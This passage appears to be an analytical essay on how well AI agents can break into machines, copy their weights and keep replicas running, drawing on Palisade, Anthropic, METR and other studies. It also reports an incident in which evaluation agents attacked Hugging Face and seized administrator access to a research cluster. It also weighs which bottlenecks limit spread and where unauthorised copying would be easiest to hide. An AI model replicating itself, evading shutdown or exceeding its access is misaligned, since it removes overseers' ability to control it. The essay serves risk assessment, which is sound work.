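Whether knowledge limits an agent depends on how hard the other steps are. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, describes a study in which an agent found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of about 37%. The table compares this study with two models from the Palisade experiment and calculates how each would have done if one half of the task had never failed:

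| Agent | Getting in | Copying and serving | Overall | Overall with perfect copying and serving | Overall with perfect break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent described by Clark | 42% | 88% | 37% | 42% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 83% | 81% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 35% | 33% | 94% | 35% |

In the study that Clark describes, perfect copying and serving would have raised the success rate by only 5 percentage points, whereas it would have nearly tripled GPT-5.4's rate. The set-ups probably explain much of this difference. The agent in the first study was given ready-made tools for the replication steps, so it needed less skill to carry them out. Palisade's targets each had one easy vulnerability and no further defences, so breaking in took little skill. An agent outside the laboratory might have neither advantage, and these results don't settle whether breaking in or copying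 and serving the model would then limit it more.

### What notes can add

Small models, at least, still lack some written knowledge that would help them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Zhou and Freeman let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves. Success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If the notes were the only thing that changed, the first generation lacked some knowledge that could be written down.

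This gain would raise an agent's chance of completing seven installations in a row from 0.4% to 30%. But 84% was the best result, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

A group of agents can also use notes to improve without a better model, so a test that starts every agent without notes would underestimate the group.

### Were the tests too easy?

Several security specialists think the published experiments show less than their headlines suggest. Jamieson O'Reilly, for example, objects that the test environments were soft. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the Palisade agents had performed "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, criticises Zhou and Freeman's network test. Nolan reports that Kurtzer points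 out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were told to spread, and the target machines required no login. He considers the experiment "engineered to succeed" and says it still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed.

These are good objections to any claim that agents could spread across the internet today. They are weaker against the claim about serving skill, because a missing login makes it easier to get into a machine but doesn't help an agent match a runtime to the hardware.

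The lack of a login in Zhou and Freeman's test even counts against the argument's third premise. Small models failed to complete the test although they had free access to every machine and didn't have to pay for anything. Either a lack of practical skill or trouble keeping a long task on track stopped them, so these models are missing more than access, money and hardware.

The Palisade conditions made serving easier too. Every target had the right GPUs and enough disk space. The agents had to find the model's files themselves, but the instructions told them which machine to look on. On a server an agent found by itself, the drivers might be old or another user's work might fill the GPUs, so Claude Opus 4.6 would probably succeed less than 81% of the time. However, Air and colleagues didn't adapt their harnesses to particular open-weight models or train any model for the task. Either step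 could raise the success rates.

### Facts about targets, and help from people

The bottleneck that Air and colleagues identify is partly a lack of knowledge, though calling it "access" obscures this. Before an agent can gain access to a GPU server, it has to learn which machines have a GPU, and no textbook or manual contains an up-to-date list. In the Palisade experiment, the agents didn't have to find the target because the researchers gave them its name.

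A person who wanted an agent to spread could supply much of what it lacks, including money, an account, a first machine and a tested installation script. Air and colleagues therefore treat deliberate release by people as a separate threat from an agent acting on its own initiative. They note that every model that completed their test is publicly available, as are the harnesses for the open-weight models. Watkins thinks criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term concern than a frontier model roaming the internet. When people are involved, a test of the model's own knowledge would be a poor measure of how far the operation could get.

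### From one machine to a frontier deployment

Every model the Fudan and Palisade agents installed fit on a single machine. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, about 41 times as many as the larger Qwen model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would take 5,000 GB. Holding them would require 63 GPUs with 80 GB each, which in practice means eight machines with eight GPUs each. At the hourly prices Air and colleagues give for H100s, those machines would cost about $117,000 to $187,000 a month.

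Watkins told Live Science that it isn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate itself, because such a model needs so many resources. Besides getting the hardware, the agent would have to know how to divide the model among several machines, get the network between them working properly and run the developer's private software, none of which is needed to start vLLM on two H100s.

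A frontier agent might manage the parts that developers have documented, since engineers have already rebuilt DeepSeek's system from public descriptions. The Palisade results support the argument for models of up to about 120 billion parameters on standard hardware, but they are not direct evidence for or against it for a model dozens of times larger.

### Keeping a copy running for days

There is little evidence about how well replicas operate over long periods. Palisade's chain of replicas across three continents took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it while the last replica was still working. According to Albeu, models tested on RepliBench had trouble keeping copies running for long periods.

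A copy on fast hardware needs to last only about an hour to make another. On Zhou and Freeman's television boxes, their 26-billion-parameter model would need at least 71 hours to set up one new host, about 26 times as long as the whole Palisade chain. Suppose that a server has a 1% chance each hour of developing a fault that its agent can't repair:

| Time the server has to run | Chance of surviving |
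|---|---|
| 2 hours 41 minutes | 97% |
| 71 hours | 49% |
| 150 hours | 22% |

Researchers would rarely notice this fault rate in a test as short as Palisade's, but on slow devices it would stop about half the copies or more before they set up one new host. Standard tools can restart a server after an ordinary crash, so the faults that matter here are those that someone has to diagnose, such as an update that makes the driver incompatible with the runtime. Practical skill could therefore still limit replication on slow hardware even if agents become very good at installation.

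### Palisade's case that the barriers are temporary

Air and colleagues accept most of the limits on their experiment but expect them to weaken. Capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are installing GPUs, so the number of usable targets should grow. They add that their two Qwen3.6 models each have fewer than 40 billion parameters, the limit that the research group Epoch AI uses for models that run on consumer GPUs of the RTX 5090 generation.

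Palisade didn't test the models on such a GPU. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, while the A100 in the experiment had 80 GB. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would leave about 5 GB for the cache and everything else. The agent would probably have to work with a shorter context, and some of the Palisade runs already ended because the agent ran out of context. Quantizing the model further would free some memory but might make the agent less capable.

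The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolates from the times and success rates it measured. In the simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 replicas in twelve hours if it has unlimited targets. Palisade presents this as an upper limit, because its targets were weak and the agents knew which machines to attack.

The figure can be reproduced by assuming that every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The number of copies then multiplies by 1.81 in each of the 16 rounds in twelve hours, reaching about 13,000 (1.81¹⁶). But the Opus agents in the experiment installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs against the first target. If every copy had that success rate, there would be about 16 copies (1.19¹⁶) after twelve hours.

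Targets are unlimited in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how capable the copies are. Hardware would eventually stop the faster growth, since 13,000 copies of the larger Qwen model would fill 26,000 H100s, but the supply of GPUs would hardly matter at 16 copies. The skill of each copy therefore determines whether the population ever gets near the hardware limit.

### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

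Zhou and Freeman expect small models to soon be capable enough to replicate. They use GLM-5.2, which completed their simplified replication test, as the level small models must reach. They measured how fast small open-weight models have improved and extended the trend. If that trend continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that spread by copying their weights "may be possible soon after". A Reuters report in The Straits Times makes a stronger claim, that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

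The trend only has to continue for a few months, so that part of the forecast seems fairly safe. A small model that matches GLM-5.2 in general ability is less certain to match it at replication. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of its Palisade runs and GPT-5.1 in none, though both came out in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart and reached 81% and 33%. All four were leading models when they came out, and they were probably closer in general ability than in replication.

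GLM-5.2 is also an uncertain marker of the ability required. It was the only open-weight model to complete the test, so the minimum could be anywhere between its level and that of the best open-weight model that failed. If the minimum is below GLM-5.2's level, the date would be earlier. Outside the test, an agent would also have to deal with the security steps that the researchers removed, which would make the date later.

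A common objection is that capable models don't fit on cheap devices. Each of Zhou and Freeman's television boxes has 4 GB of memory. Even at half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would take up 372 GB, all the memory of 93 boxes. The forecast is that small models will become as capable as GLM-5.2. But even a 9-billion-parameter model would take up 4.5 GB, slightly too much for one box, and the 26-billion-parameter model was very slow on fifteen boxes. Even if the forecast comes true, a replicator could still depend on many unreliable devices at once. Zhou and Freeman agree that it would spread slowly.

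They are also unsure that replication would happen on household devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them on two other possibilities: a powerful model that breaks into data centres and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. Serving skill would probably matter most on household devices, where an agent has to adapt to one unusual machine after another. In data centres, the hardware is better documented, and gaining access would be the harder part.

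### Copying where the servers already run

Early work on this threat focused on agents that have left their developer's control. Air and colleagues credit METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR has since studied agents inside AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that models at four companies could start "minimal rogue deployments" there but were very bad at key parts of the process.

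Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely where someone has already built the infrastructure to run powerful models, as Albeu reports. In such a place, the developer's engineers have already done most of the work that replication tests measure:

| Kind of knowledge | What the existing system makes unnecessary | What the agent still has to know |
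|---|---|---|
| General serving knowledge | Estimating memory, choosing hardware and dividing the model among GPUs | Enough to understand the company's deployment tools |
| Practical serving skill | Getting the drivers, the runtime and the private software to work together | What to do if a new copy doesn't start |
| Deployment-specific knowledge | Little, unless the tools label each model clearly | Which service or files belong to its own model, and where there is free capacity |

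Gray's view is persuasive for closed models. Their software is private and they may need dozens of GPUs, so a copy could run almost nowhere else. The view is weaker for open-weight models, because an agent can download the files and rent one suitable machine.

An agent also has to be inside the developer's network with the right permissions, and most agents that work for customers are not. If an agent did copy itself there, the developer would still own every machine involved, so it could shut the copy down if it knew the copy existed. Whether it knew would depend on how well it keeps track of what its machines are running.

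In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents from one of its cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents later set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI or even exfiltrated their weights, but nothing in that evidence shows that either happened. OpenAI describes the cluster as supporting its virtual machine environments, so it may not have held any model weights. Even with full control of it, the agents might still have had to find out where their own weights were.

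### Replication in developers' safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given replication less weight in their safety policies over time, as Air and colleagues describe. Anthropic's policy originally required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards, for replication. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), replication alone has not been enough to require those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (2025).

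Measured ability to replicate rose over much of the same period. The AI Security Institute recorded an increase from 5% to 60% on models released up to October 2025, and the Palisade results for 2026 are higher still for the best model. The policy changes are therefore poor evidence that models can't replicate. According to Air and colleagues, neither company now has to delay a release or apply ASL-3 just because a model has become good at copying itself. Another dangerous ability in the same model may still trigger safeguards.

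If practical skill is the main limit, a capability threshold is useful because rising test scores give a developer some warning. The threshold is less useful if Gray is right about where copying is likely. An agent that can't build a deployment from scratch would score badly on RepliBench, but it might be allowed to start another copy of a service that its developer already runs.
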